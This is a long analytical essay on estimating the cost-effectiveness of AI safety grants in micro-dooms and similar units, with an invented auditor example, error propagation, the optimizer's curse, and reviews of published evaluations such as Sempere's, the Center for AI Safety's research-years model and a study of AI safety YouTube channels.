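If the field spends $1 billion a year, that is an average of 10x. But the adviser assumed that 1% more funding, or $10 million, would add only 0.1% to the field's value, because the best people and the easiest projects already have money:

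(2% × 0.1% ÷ $10 million) ÷ (1% ÷ $5 billion) = 1x

The tenfold drop comes entirely from the 0.1% figure, and it is hard to see how anyone could measure that. The field's total value is just as uncertain. At 1x, a 2% future-improvement is worth $10 billion, but Stein-Perlman has valued a year of the same field at about 50 billion marginal dollars. That higher value fits a marginal dollar at 1x only if 1% more funding adds 0.02% to the field's value rather than 0.1%.

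### An invented grant to an auditor

The grant in this example and all its numbers are invented. A funder is considering a $5 million grant to a new third-party auditor, an organisation independent of AI companies that would test their models and check their safety claims.

The estimator begins by writing down what "works" means. For example, the auditor might count as working if at least two leading companies let it test models before release and then delay or change a release because of what it finds. Without a definition like this, two people can both give a 10% chance that it works and mean different things, and nobody can check the prediction later.

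Next comes the benefit. The estimator puts the risk of takeover at 40% and guesses that a twentieth of that risk runs through flaws that an outsider could find in time. A working auditor would catch and stop one in 20 of those cases:

40 points × 5% × 5% = 0.1 points

That is ten basis points, or 1,000 micro-dooms. The estimator gives the auditor a 10% chance of working, since companies have little reason to let a new organisation delay their products. There is a 50% chance that another funder would pay for much the same thing if this one declined, so the counterfactual share is 50%:

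1,000 micro-dooms × 10% × 50% = 50 micro-dooms

Fifty micro-dooms equal half a basis point, so this $5 million grant costs $10 million per basis point, or $100,000 per micro-doom. If the risk is 40%, a 1x grant costs $83 million per basis point, which makes this grant 8.3x.

The calculation uses five guesses about the auditor and the risk, and a reader who disagrees with one can change it and immediately see the effect. For example, if the auditor would stop one case in 100 instead of one in 20, the estimate becomes 1.7x.

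This version doesn't include a speed-up. Suppose instead that a rival auditor would certainly open two years after the funded one. Tuberculosis kills people every year, so each year of earlier treatment is worth about as much as the next. But a catastrophe happens once, so starting an auditor two years early helps only if the dangerous release comes in those two years. If a fifth of the relevant risk falls in that period, the estimator should replace the 50% with 20%, and the grant averts 20 micro-dooms. Coefficient's default of five years would be a poor guide here, because the benefit depends on how much risk falls in the gap.

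### Common mistakes

Using average value to decide whether to give additional money is probably the most expensive mistake. On the adviser's figures, a donor who valued the next $10 million at the field's average of 10x would overrate it tenfold. A new organisation like the auditor has no earlier spending to average over, but a funder can still make this mistake when deciding how much to give. If the first $3 million would avert 40 of the 50 micro-dooms, it is worth about 11x, and the last $2 million is worth only 4.2x. A funder with a bar of 5x should then give $3 million, even though the full $5 million clears the bar on average.

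When several funders or grants contribute to one result, their estimates can count the same impact more than once. Suppose two funders each pay half of the auditor's $5 million, and neither half would be enough alone. Each can truthfully say that 50 micro-dooms depended on its $2.5 million, and each can report 16.7x. Anyone who adds up their reports will count 100 micro-dooms instead of 50. Each figure is a fair guide to that funder's own choice, provided the other is certain to pay. Hickman's rule of dividing credit by share of cost is safer for public totals, and gives each funder 8.3x.

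Two grants made one after the other can also be credited with the same result. Coefficient Giving dealt with this in its estimate for an animal welfare group that had persuaded companies to promise better treatment of chickens. Chickens benefit only when a company keeps its promise, and other campaigners may have to press it to do so. Staff therefore applied an adjustment, usually 40% to 60%, to the value of each new promise to allow for that later work. When they credited the group with progress on older promises, they made a similar adjustment for the work of winning them. Together with the division of credit among groups, these adjustments cut the number of animals in the estimate from 34 million to 5.4 million. AI safety funders would need a similar adjustment for laws, since one grant may help pass a law and another may pay for efforts to get regulators to enforce it.

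Estimators can also take the same discount twice, which makes a good grant look worse. The lead-paint estimate shows how hard this is to spot from outside. Staff expected a handheld scanner to remove 0.16% of a lead burden worth about $2.3 trillion, or roughly $3.6 billion. They gave the development of the method 10% of the credit, multiplied by a speed-up of eight years, and then took 80% of the result as the funder's own share:

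$3.6 billion × 10% × 8 × 80% ≈ $2.3 billion

Staff divided this by the project's total cost of about $350,000. That is correct if the other 20% of the credit belongs to people who did earlier work. But if it belongs to other funders whose money is already in the $350,000, staff should have divided by their own share of the cost, and the true ratio is a quarter higher. The grant meets the bar in both cases.

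Cost estimates often leave out much of the value of people's time, because the grant pays a salary, or nothing, for work that would have been worth much more elsewhere. The budget may omit volunteers and board members, and it doesn't include the company engineers who would have to answer the auditor's questions. The largest omission is probably the founder's time. Stein-Perlman values a year of an established researcher's work at $10 million. At that value, the field loses about 12 micro-dooms at 1x when a grant hires one away from another safety group for a year. The adviser thinks this kind of loss is large for the field as a whole but small when a funder adds a little more money. That seems plausible if the money goes to existing teams, but less so if it starts a new organisation around an experienced founder.

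The formula multiplies the benefit by the chance of success, so it counts every failure as zero and leaves out possible harm. That may be close enough for a drug trial, but Stein-Perlman argues that giving money to useless projects and "grifters" is worse than burning it. A weak auditor might approve dangerous models and give legislators a reason not to require anything stricter. If there is a 5% chance of this, and it would do as much harm as success would do good, the grant's expected value halves. Political spending can also backfire by provoking the other side to spend more.

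The table applies these corrections one at a time to the invented auditor. It also includes a case where the auditor needs $10 million from other funders before it can work, just as the statin needed further trials.

| Change to the invented estimate | Net micro-dooms averted | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | $5 million | 8.3x |
| A rival would open two years later | 20 | $5 million | 3.3x |
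| A researcher leaves another safety group for a year | 38 | $5 million | 6.3x |
| 5% chance of an equally large harm | 25 | $5 million | 4.2x |
| Others must add $10 million | 50 | $15 million | 2.8x |

Together, these modest-looking changes turn a grant that began at 8.3x into one that does slight harm. The rival auditor and the chance of harm reduce the benefit to ten micro-dooms, which is less than the 12 lost by moving the researcher. Estimators who stop after the first version will tend to overrate grants, because the factors that are easiest to forget mostly lower the estimate.

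Some people skip the grant and estimate the value of its whole field from three factors: importance, tractability and neglectedness. 80,000 Hours defines them so that their product is a cost-effectiveness:

(good done ÷ % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved ÷ % more resources) × (% more resources ÷ extra dollars)

Multiplying the three factors cancels the middle terms and leaves the good done per extra dollar, so anyone who knew all three would already know the answer. The factors can help compare two narrow problems of the same kind, such as malaria and diabetes, but for a single grant they add guesses about a field to guesses about the project.

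They can also introduce errors of their own, usually because the three factors describe problems of different sizes. Suppose an estimator measures importance by the whole risk from AI but counts only the nonprofits' $1 billion as resources. Reliability research inside companies and the work of regulators may lower the same risk. If total spending, including theirs, is $10 billion a year, an extra $10 million is an increase of 0.1%, not 1%, and the estimate is ten times too high.

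Widening the problem can have the same effect. By a popular rule of thumb, most problems differ in tractability by no more than a factor of 100. Someone who describes the auditor's field as "making sure that every country governs AI well" instead of "getting companies to accept audits" might claim a thousand times the importance. Hardly anybody works on the wider problem either, so neglectedness stays about the same. Even if tractability is reduced by the full factor of 100, the field looks ten times better, although the money would go to the same auditor. A forum member suggests imagining a specific expansion instead, such as 400 more people in technical safety research, and asking how much they would achieve in a year compared with the people already there.

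Multiplying averages can cause a subtler error. If one factor tends to be low when another is high, the product of their averages is too large, as AllAmericanBreakfast and another forum user discuss in *AllAmericanBreakfast comments on Biases in our estimates of Scale, Neglectedness and Solvability?*. Suppose a problem is equally likely to have either an importance of 10 and a tractability of 0.1, or a value of 1 for both. The averages are 5.5 and 0.55, which multiply to about 3, but the true product is 1 in either case.

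The auditor has this problem too. It would do the most good at reckless companies, which are the least likely to let it in. An estimator who guesses the benefit with reckless companies in mind and the probability with cooperative ones will get too high a number, even if each guess is reasonable. Estimating the benefit only for companies that would agree to an audit avoids this error, and that benefit may be well below 0.1 points.

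## How large the errors are, and when an estimate can still rank grants

An error in any one of the guesses behind the invented auditor's 8.3x makes the result wrong by the same factor. Usually several guesses are wrong, but some of the errors offset each other.

### How errors multiply

The adviser who proposed the future-improvement unit also gives a way to add up these errors. Each input gets an error factor, q, chosen so that there is a 50% chance the true value lies between the guess divided by q and the guess multiplied by q. A q of 1 means certainty. The "true value" here is the figure the estimator would settle on after thinking for a long time, though still without knowing everything.

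The method assumes that the inputs are log-normal, which means that their logarithms follow a bell curve and a guess is as likely to be three times too high as three times too low. If the errors are also independent, the error factor of the product is

exp(√((ln q₁)² + (ln q₂)² + …))

Multiplying four inputs that each have an error factor of 1.3 gives an estimate with an error factor of 1.7. The ratio between two such estimates combines the errors of both, so its error factor is 2.1. If one grant looks 2.1 times as good as another, it has a 75% chance of really being better.

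Errors of 30% would be small for AI safety. Suppose the auditor's inputs have error factors of 3 for the risk reduction if it works, 3 for its chance of working and 1.5 for the counterfactual share:

exp(√((ln 3)² + (ln 3)² + (ln 1.5)²)) ≈ 5

The auditor's true value then has a 50% chance of lying between 1.7x and 41x, and a 90% chance of lying between about 0.17x and 420x. A funder with a bar of 5x could be a little under 60% confident that the auditor clears it.

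Even this may be too confident, because the errors may not be independent. Someone who is too hopeful about AI companies may overrate both the auditor's chance of getting in and the good it would do there. If all three errors always pointed the same way, the error factor would be 3 × 3 × 1.5 = 13.5, and the even-chance range would run from 0.6x to 112x.

People also tend to give ranges that are too narrow. In Sempere's experiment with the 2018 grants, many pairs of 90% ranges didn't overlap, which suggests this problem. When two ranges don't overlap, at least one must be wrong, and that should happen in at most a fifth of pairs if the ranges are sound. Sempere thought most of the ranges were too narrow, although he hadn't made clear whether he was asking about a grant's actual value or its expected value.

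An estimator who uses ranges still has to choose a single number to publish. The average of a log-normal range is higher than its middle value, because a guess that is ten times too low is off by more than one that is ten times too high. If 8.3x is the auditor's middle value, its average is about 140x, and most of the difference comes from the small chance that all the guesses are far too low.

When Sempere replaced his single guesses for GovAI with ranges, he reported that the total rose from 8.1 basis points to 52. But the ranges he lists give a mean of about 5.2, so he seems to have misplaced a decimal point. Their median is only about 1.1, so anyone publishing an estimate should state whether it is a mean or a median.

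Splitting a question into parts makes some estimates better and others worse. In *Judgmental Decomposition*, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) tested this on 280 people and ten quantities from almanacs. People who directly guessed the yearly number of American car accidents were typically wrong by a factor of 93, while those who estimated parts and multiplied them were wrong by a factor of 1.9. For world wheat production, the error fell from a factor of 46 to 7. But splitting the question made the answers worse for three of the four smaller quantities. The typical error for the number of Argentines who move to the United States each year rose from a factor of 4.9 to 47, and people were as unsure about each part of that question as about the whole.

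The auditor estimate resembles the accidents question because few people have any feeling for a number as small as 50 micro-dooms, so a direct guess would probably be poor. But it may also resemble the Argentines question, because people may have no better feeling for the share of takeover risk that runs through flaws an outsider could find. The experiment also asked about facts that somebody could look up, not forecasts. *There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition* finds only weak evidence that multiplying probabilities improves forecasts, and cites several critics who think it makes events look less likely than they are. Readers can check a calculation in parts more easily than a single guess, but nobody has shown that it is more accurate in this field.

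### Comparing two grants

Suppose a second group applies to start an auditor, and its estimate is as uncertain as the first one's. If the funder works out each estimate separately, the two estimates must differ by a factor of about 9.7 before the funder can be 75% confident which grant is better.

But both groups want to do the same job, so the funder can use one figure for the risk reduction from a working auditor. If that figure is three times too high, it inflates both estimates equally and leaves their ratio unchanged. Only errors in the chances of success and the counterfactual shares can then put the grants in the wrong order, so a gap of about 5.2-fold between the estimates is enough to rank them.

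Errors in a shared figure can change the ranking if different people estimate that figure separately. In *Estimates vs. head-to-head comparisons*, Alice and Bob each study a project that would cut carbon emissions. Each estimates how many tonnes the project would save and how much good a tonne does, and they choose the project with the higher product. They didn't need to estimate the value of a tonne, since it is the same for both projects. Their guesses are unbiased but noisy, so if Bob's is higher, they may choose his project even though Alice's saves more carbon.

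One person working alone can make the same mistake, because people tend to give different answers when asked the same question twice. A funder can avoid it by keeping a single list of values for shared goals, or by comparing the grants step by step, asking which would reach more companies and which would do more at each one.

The climate team at Founders Pledge, which advises donors, relies heavily on comparisons like these. *How we think about expected impact in climate philanthropy* (Ackva, Phelan and colleagues, 2023) begins with pairs of similar projects and extends the method to projects that work in different ways. The team doesn't think a separate estimate for each charity can support a claim of high impact when so many of the estimate's inputs are open to choice.

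A funder that has to choose today can act on less than 75% confidence. If one auditor's estimate is 1.5 times the other's and nothing else separates them, the higher one is the better bet, even though it has only about a 55% chance of being the better grant. In theory the funder should maximise expected value, so it might prefer a grant that turns out worse nine times in ten if the tenth case is good enough. But it shouldn't spend much to act on a 55% chance, or tell the rejected applicant that the estimates proved the other grant was better.

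Errors cancel least in comparisons between different kinds of work, which are the choices that matter most. Estimates for two auditors share most of their inputs, but estimates for an auditor and a campaign for new laws may share only the probability of takeover. One reader of the adviser's post agreed that choosing between kinds of work matters more than choosing within them, but found the adviser's calculations much less convincing for that purpose.

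### Why the highest estimate is usually too high

Funders estimate many grants and fund those that score highest, which favours grants they happened to overestimate. The estimates for the funded grants therefore tend to be too high, even if each estimate is unbiased by itself. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse.

Luke Muehlhauser's *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives how large the curse is when all the options are equally good. On average, the highest of three estimates is too high by 0.85 standard deviations of the error, and the highest of 30 by about two. With errors as large as the auditor's, one standard deviation is a factor of about 11. If three grants are all worth exactly 1x, the highest estimate will then typically be about 7.5x, and with 30 such grants it will be over 100x. An auditor grant that came top of a short list at 8.3x could therefore easily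 be ordinary.

The curse also leads donors to pick speculative grants over well-understood ones. In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the blogger titotal simulated 30 charities whose true effects all came from the same distribution. For half of them, the errors in the estimates were four times as large as for the others. A donor who trusted the estimates picked one of these uncertain charities 93% of the time, though a better-understood charity would usually have been the right choice. Ignoring the uncertain half saved nearly twice as many lives. The result depends on uncertain charities being no better on average, which many AI safety donors would dispute.

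Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, described a correction in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). The estimator starts with a prior, a view of how good such projects usually are and how much they vary, and then averages the prior and the new estimate, giving more weight to whichever is less uncertain:

corrected value = w × estimate + (1 − w) × prior average

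w = variance of true values ÷ (variance of true values + variance of errors)

In titotal's simplest case, charities save zero lives on average, with a standard deviation of 100, and the errors have a standard deviation of 50. The weight w on an estimate is then 0.8, so an estimate of 250 lives becomes 200. If the errors have a standard deviation of 200, w falls to 0.2 and the same estimate becomes 50.

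Karnofsky gives the example of a website that ranks beers. It adds ten imaginary reviews to every beer's real ones, each with the site's average score of 3.66. A beer with three five-star reviews therefore gets 3.97, and one with a hundred gets 4.88.

For grants whose errors multiply, an estimator can apply the same formula to logarithms. The table shows the results for the auditor and for an invented grant to an established research team, which has a lower estimate but a much smaller error. Both priors are centred on 1x, with half of all grants within a factor of 3 of that under the narrow prior and within a factor of 10 under the wide one.

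| Grant | Raw estimate | Error factor | Corrected, narrow prior | Corrected, wide prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New auditor | 8.3x | 5 | 2.0x | 4.2x |
| Established research team | 4x | 1.7 | 3.1x | 3.7x |

Before the correction, the auditor looks twice as good as the research team. The research team is clearly better under the narrow prior, but the auditor is slightly ahead under the wide one. The funder's prior about grants in general therefore determines which grant ranks higher, and it isn't part of the calculation for either grant.

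A prior also increases the gap needed to be confident about which grant is better. Without one, a 9.7-fold gap between two auditors' estimates seemed to give 75% confidence. The same confidence takes a gap of about 16-fold under the wide prior and 56-fold under the narrow one. Smaller gaps still carry some information. Under the narrow prior, a tenfold gap between two raw estimates implies that the grant with the higher estimate is about twice as good, and learning that is well worth a few days' work on a $10 million decision.

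Choosing the prior is harder. David Barry, a reader of Karnofsky's post, worked through an estimate that treating a parasitic disease saves a life for $100, assuming that this figure was among the top 5% of results. If most charities of this kind fall within a range of four orders of magnitude from best to worst, the typical one saves a life for about $4,500. If the range is only one order of magnitude, the figure is $260. Barry thought this difference explained much of the disagreement between GiveWell and a rival group that trusted the published estimates more.

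Muehlhauser called the Bayesian solution "rather straightforward". Coverage Critic's *the optimizers curse wrong way reductions* (2019) disputes it, and one of Muehlhauser's readers objected that the corrected figures are just more estimates. Karnofsky was also doubtful. He thought that people can rarely write down a good prior, and that a rough formula may leave out so much of what they know that they would do better to state an intuition and let others argue with it.

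The philosopher Toby Ord replied that his group, Giving What We Can, adjusted its estimates informally but quoted the raw numbers because other people could use them as data. His approach seems better for publication, because readers can apply their own priors to a raw estimate with an error range but can't easily recover the raw estimate from an informally adjusted figure.

The estimated probability of takeover may itself be too high if AI drew attention for being the most alarming of many possible threats. In *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?*, titotal (2026) simulated 100 possible threats to humanity and found that the most alarming estimate was typically too high by a factor of 60,000. The simulation assumes that estimates are wrong by a factor of 100 or more about a third of the time, which titotal inferred from how widely experts disagree. It also bases the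 spread of true risks on things like earthquakes and wars, which titotal admits is a weak analogy. And it models first impressions, so it doesn't account for the years researchers have spent studying AI since it first looked dangerous. If the estimated probability of takeover were far too high, the two auditors would keep their order, but both could rank below work that improves the future in other ways.

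### Grants that might do harm

These formulas for multiplied errors can't change an estimate from positive to negative, so they leave out the possibility that a grant is harmful. For example, 8.3x divided by five is still positive. Sempere had this problem when he combined his participants' answers using a method that works only for positive values, because some participants had given negative ones. One participant's final range for GovAI was −16 to 54.

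An Open Philanthropy grantmaker found it harder to judge whether a grant would help or harm than how large its effect would be. Every AI project this person investigated seemed nearly as likely to do harm as good. Colleagues raised the same problem in an announcement inviting proposals for measuring what language models can do. Better measurements might help people prepare for dangerous systems, but they might also attract investment and help companies improve their models faster. The staff member who wrote the announcement believed the benefits were larger.

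When a grant's expected benefit and harm nearly cancel out, a small error in either can change the estimate a lot. If the auditor has a 10% chance of working and a 9% chance of doing equally great harm, the grant is worth 0.83x. If the chance of harm is 8%, the grant is worth twice as much, and if it is 11%, the funder would do better to keep the money. No one can estimate the chance of harm to within a percentage point, so the calculation can't rank the auditor against other grants here.

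The grantmaker responded by funding mostly research that adds to general knowledge and programmes that train people. This only postpones the difficulty, because the people trained will have to choose projects of their own, although they may know more by then. A funder who approves the auditor by intuition, without a calculation, has still judged that the good outweighs the harm. A published estimate would be more useful if it gave the chance of harm its own line, so that readers could see whether the estimator considered it or implicitly assumed it was zero.

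### Whether rough estimates are worth making

Dickens, who favours rough estimates, conceded in his reply to Trazzi that changing the invented inputs would radically change the results. He linked to his own model, which compared ordinary animal advocacy with a test of how AI systems treat animals, and warned that its inputs were "extremely made-up". A reader who knew the project soon told him it had cost about a tenth of what he had assumed.

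A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund had once suggested that funders compare projects by micro-dooms per dollar, but by 2025 he thought correct estimates were so difficult that grantmakers mostly had to rely on qualitative judgement. He believed that most grantmakers agreed. Karnofsky's point about what formulas leave out gives this position some support, since a grantmaker who has met a founder knows things that are hard to enter in a spreadsheet. But the optimizer's curse also affects qualitative judgement. As titotal points out, a funder who ranks applicants by gut feeling favours those it has overrated, and has no error range with which to correct for this.

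Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, thought that estimates were bound to fail if they ignored the field's basic disagreements. He suggested that each estimate state a set of assumptions about AI and then give the effect, under those assumptions, of an extra million dollars for the project.

For the auditor, for example, the estimate has so far assumed that 5% of takeover risk comes from flaws an outsider could find. That share would be 20% on the view that dangerous models will mostly have flaws that show up in tests, and 0.5% on the view that they will mostly hide their flaws. The table compares the auditor with an invented grant for research on detecting deception in AI systems.

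| Grant | If flaws show up in tests | If models hide their flaws |
|---|---|---|
| New auditor | 33x | 0.8x |
| Research on detecting deception | 2x | 20x |

A donor who gives the first view a probability of more than about 38% should fund the auditor, and anyone less confident in it should fund the research. Two people who disagree about AI could therefore both accept the table and still fund different grants. A single average would not have shown that the choice depends on this probability.

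The conditional estimates in each column can still be wrong by a factor of five. The number of worldviews also grows quickly, because people disagree about when powerful AI will arrive, whether governments will regulate it, and how models will behave. An organisation that chooses its own assumptions can pick ones that make its grants look good, so a funder should apply the same worldviews to every grant it publishes.

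Jason Green-Lowe argues more aggressively for estimating. He ran the Center for AI Policy, a lobbying group that stopped work in 2025 after several of the main funders turned it down, so he has a personal stake in how they decide. He thinks an evaluation with numbers, even one containing mistakes, will probably be more accurate than one without numbers. He argues that if grantmakers can't say even to the nearest power of ten how many micro-dooms a project would avert, they don't know enough to choose between projects. They might as well fund every plausible applicant in the most effective category, which he thinks is advocacy.

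The first claim is too strong, since splitting up a question made some of MacGregor and Armstrong's participants less accurate. The second is wrong when the projects are similar. A funder may not know whether a working auditor would avert ten micro-dooms or ten thousand, but can still see that one applicant has experienced testers and agreements with two AI companies while the other has neither. The unknown benefit is the same for both, so it doesn't affect the choice.

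Green-Lowe's argument is stronger when a funder turns down a lobbying group to pay for more research. Little cancels out in a comparison of those two, so the decision depends on a view of how much each is worth, and the funder should be able to say roughly what that view is. But his fallback also depends on such a view, because nobody can know that advocacy is the most effective category without first comparing it with research.

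## Estimates published so far, and what readers did with them

People outside the large funders have tried to make such comparisons in public since at least 2021. Most hoped to rank organisations but fell short of a full ranking. The people they evaluated found many of the mistakes in their work.

### Sempere's evaluations

In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, Sempere (2021) looked up 23 grants, totaling $803,650, that the fund had made at least two years earlier. He searched for each grantee online and consulted few people. Eleven grants had done at least as well as expected and six had done worse. He found very little about the other six, which had received 36% of the money. That didn't prove they had failed. When he followed up with some grantees he couldn't find online, he learned that they had produced work but hadn't published it, or had put it where few people would look.

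Sempere published the totals but only two of the individual assessments, partly to spare the grantees. One assessed Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety and had received $39,000. Miles's nine videos since the grant averaged 107,000 views, and Sempere estimated the cost at about 7 cents a view. He thought even 30 cents would be cheap, but the value depended on whether the videos produced researchers or donors, which he couldn't measure.

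Later the same month, *Shallow evaluations of longtermist organizations* (Sempere, 2021) examined a dozen groups concerned with the long-term future. Sempere had hoped to produce GiveWell-style estimates with far wider ranges, but ended up with lists of questions and tentative answers. To rank the groups, he would have had to answer every question with a number and convert the results to a common unit. He did attempt an estimate for LessWrong, which had a staff of about six. If 100 votes on its posts represent two weeks of research, the 40,000 votes cast in 2020 represent about 17 years of research. But he had assumed the conversion rate between votes and research, and people might have published many of the posts elsewhere.

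Sempere estimated that his review of the fund's grants contained two significant mistakes and about six minor ones, and that his earlier evaluation of ten prize-winning forum posts had significant errors in at least three. He advised readers not to base real decisions on the new evaluations.

Readers soon found more problems. One of the dozen groups, ALLFED, studies how to feed people after a disaster such as a nuclear war. Its own model gave a 95% probability that the next dollar would do more good there than in AI safety. With Sempere's inputs, the probability fell to about 50%. David Denkenberger of ALLFED replied with an example in which nuclear war has a 10% chance of happening and would destroy 10% of the future's value. If preparation prevented half of that loss, it would improve the future by 0.5 percentage points. Sempere realised that he had misunderstood this part of the model,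 and he raised his upper limit on the share of the damage that preparation would prevent from 5% to 15%.

He still thought ALLFED's figures were too high. He asked whether somebody with $100 million in 1980 could have made the covid pandemic even 10% less bad. Denkenberger answered that governments had already spent billions preparing for pandemics, but he could find no one preparing to feed whole populations for years, so the first money spent on that should achieve more. The exchange cleared up the misreading, but they still disagreed about what preparation can achieve.

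Sempere had also written that ALLFED hadn't answered his questions about its budget. ALLFED could find no such questions, and he concluded that he had probably confused two similar web domains. If he had sent ALLFED a draft, it could have told him before he published that it couldn't find the questions.

An anonymous reviewer called Larks did this kind of work for longer, publishing long yearly reviews of AI safety charities. In the discussion of Eevee (2023), *Why isn't there a charity evaluator for longtermist projects?*, Larks said the reviews had become "a huge amount of somewhat painful work". The reviews got plenty of votes, but so did posts that took much less effort, and Larks never knew how many people the reviews helped.

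### The Center for AI Safety's research-years

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that trains and recruits researchers, used models to estimate the benefits of programmes for students and for professionals in quality-adjusted research-years. One such year is 2,000 hours of work done now, by a research scientist of average ability at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness (making AI systems resist inputs designed to fool them). An hour of a professor's time counts ten times as much as an hour of a scientist's, and an hour of an engineer's or a PhD student's time counts a tenth as much as a scientist's.

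For each participant, the Center for AI Safety's *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023) adds up the following product over 60 years:

research time × role × ability × relevance of topic × productivity × discount for delay × chance of still working in AI

The modellers did this twice, with and without the programme, and divided the difference by the cost. One programme was a competition to detect "trojans", harmful behaviours that someone has hidden in a model. Staff rated the relevance of this topic at 10, ten times that of adversarial robustness. They guessed that the researchers who entered already spent half their time on it and the other half on topics rated at 0.1, which gives an average of 5.05. They assumed the competition raised that average to 5.15 in later years. The change is tiny, but the model applies it to many people for the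 rest of their careers.

| Programme | Cost | Research-years gained | Research-years per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship for secondary-school students | $9 million | 43 | 4.7 |
| Summer course for undergraduates | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Funding one PhD student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |
| Student group at a leading university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Funding one scientist for a year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
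| Research stipends for undergraduates | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Trojan competition | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| Workshop at a leading conference | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Social event at the same conference | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |

The bottom row is hard to believe, because a $5,200 social event comes out nearly twice as valuable as a year of work by the scientist in the table, who has ten times the average ability and works on a topic rated at ten. Staff counted anyone who stayed for more than about five minutes as attending, and assumed that the event moved attendees' research very slightly towards safety. Many attendees were professors, whose time counts tenfold. If the event didn't change anybody's research, it achieved nothing. A social event can absorb very little money, so the Center for AI Safety didn't conclude that it should stop running workshops and competitions.

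The comparison of students with professionals depends on how much one values research now against research later. The Center's model discounts research by 20% for each year of delay, on the grounds that new fields tend to grow fast and the first people in them influence everyone who follows. At that rate, one research-year today is worth six in eight years, which is about when a third-year undergraduate would finish a PhD. Other people expect the best safety research to need more advanced models than exist today. Someone who thinks research becomes 20% more valuable each year would trade one research-year today for only 0.23 in eight years. Switching from the first view to the second makes the later research about 26 times as valuable relative to today's. The undergraduate stipends and the trojan competition are almost level in the table, so a much smaller change of view would put the stipends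 ahead.

Opinions about which research topics are relevant matter even more. The Center found that switching between two plausible views could change a result more than a thousandfold. It also modelled an imaginary competition with a smaller prize, on a topic it rated at 100, and got 9,900 research-years per million dollars instead of 390. Most of the other inputs were first guesses made after "a short moment of thought". Atlas's organisers were too busy to check theirs, so the modellers tried to guess generously, but Atlas still came last. The unit also gives no value to political work, such as a legislator's or lobbyist's.

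The Center published its code, and a few readers worked through it. One couldn't see how funding a scientist for one year could produce 84 research-years. The modellers explained that they multiplied tenfold ability by a topic rating of ten to get 100, which a discount for delay and a small allowance for productivity reduced to 84. Another reader searched the code for the tenfold ability and found every ability setting was one. A third asked whether the Center had changed any programme because of the results.

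There is little sign that anyone still uses these models. Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen made the next big attempt in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* (2025). They wrote that it was hard to find anything public comparing the results of different kinds of AI safety work, although the Center's models had been public for two years.

### How the YouTube study worked

Abramovitch and Chen wanted to build a "GiveWell for AI safety" and started with videos because anyone can watch them and YouTube counts the views. Both had an interest in the results, since Chen runs Manifund and Abramovitch is one of its regrantors. Chen wrote in the introduction to Manifund's copy of the study that videos were among Manifund's most popular projects and that it might fund more.

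They measured each channel in quality-adjusted viewer-minutes per dollar:

quality-adjusted viewer-minutes = views × video length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm

Qa is the quality of the audience. It is 1 for a person chosen at random from the world and higher for viewers with more influence or talent. An audience of just the American president might score a billion. Qf is the fidelity of the message, meaning how important it is and how well it comes across. An average Robert Miles video scores 1. Qm runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the message matches what the person using the formula wants viewers to hear.

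Abramovitch wrote a script to collect view counts and video lengths, and assumed that people watched 33% of each video unless the creator sent him better data. For costs, he added the market value of any unpaid work to what the creator had spent, because otherwise creators could improve their scores by not paying themselves. He then subtracted income from advertising and sponsors. This tripled the score of the podcast Cognitive Revolution, which cost about $750,000 over two years and earned $500,000, for a net cost of $250,000. A channel that broke even would have an infinite score, and Abramovitch admitted that the podcast "somewhat breaks" his formulas.

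He fixed some errors before publication by asking the channels. He had guessed that viewers watched half of each video on Drew Spartz's channel, AI Species, but Spartz sent data showing that they watched about a third. He had also used public records to estimate the funding of Rational Animations, which makes animated explainers, at about $3.5 million. The channel told him it was nearly $4.4 million.

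Abramovitch and Chen found that good channels produced 150 to 300 quality-adjusted viewer-minutes per dollar. They calculated that a dollar would buy about eight minutes of viewing if spent on promoting an existing YouTube video or on a Super Bowl advertisement, and ten if spent on paying people the world's average wage to watch. Tripling the Super Bowl figure to account for its mostly American audience gives 24 minutes.

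These comparisons are less favourable to the channels than they look, because some of the advertising figures are not adjusted for quality. The study's unadjusted figure for Miles's channel was 31.6 million viewer-minutes for $1 million, or 32 per dollar. That is four times the figure for advertising, and the rest of his lead came from a quality weight of 12. The results are also averages, not marginal figures, as Abramovitch acknowledged.

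### Wrong data

Michaël Trazzi, who had asked for public estimates of AI safety charities, runs two of the channels in the study. Within a day of publication, he wrote that his TikTok channel should score 389 instead of 18. He said the study had badly undercounted the time people spent watching his videos and had put his costs at $24,000, when he had worked for only four weeks on a Manifund grant that paid $2,000 a week.

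Abramovitch said he welcomed corrections to data, but he defended his cost estimate and raised it. Trazzi had been posting about once a day for 13 weeks, so Abramovitch valued his time at $2,000 a week, or $26,000 in total, whether or not anyone had paid for it. The table shows how much each choice matters, including the quality weight that Trazzi later proposed for the channel.

| Version of the estimate | Cost | Quality weight | Score per dollar |
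|---|---|---|---|
| As published | $24,000 | 0.1 | 18 |
| Trazzi's viewing data | $24,000 | 0.1 | 130 |
| Trazzi's viewing data, Abramovitch's new cost | $26,000 | 0.1 | 120 |
| Trazzi's viewing data and cost | $8,000 | 0.1 | 389 |
| Trazzi's viewing data, cost and quality weight | $8,000 | 1.0 | about 3,900 |

The only clear factual error was in the viewing data. The study counted everybody's unpaid time, so by its own method the best figure is probably about 120, provided that Trazzi worked full time for all 13 weeks. That is nearly seven times the published score and less than a third of Trazzi's own figure.

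Miles replied four days after publication. He calculated that the study had underestimated his cost-effectiveness by a factor of 12.5 to 14.8, because he had received only about $300,000 and because the study had left out his popular videos for another channel, Computerphile. Much of this is again a dispute about what to count. Chen explained that the study's $1 million cost included a rough value for ten years of Miles's time. Adding Computerphile's viewers without its costs would also overstate Miles's cost-effectiveness. The clear error is that the study counted 32 million viewer-minutes for his own channel, while his records show 46 million. Correcting only that, with the cost kept at $1 million, raises his cost-effectiveness by a little under 50%.

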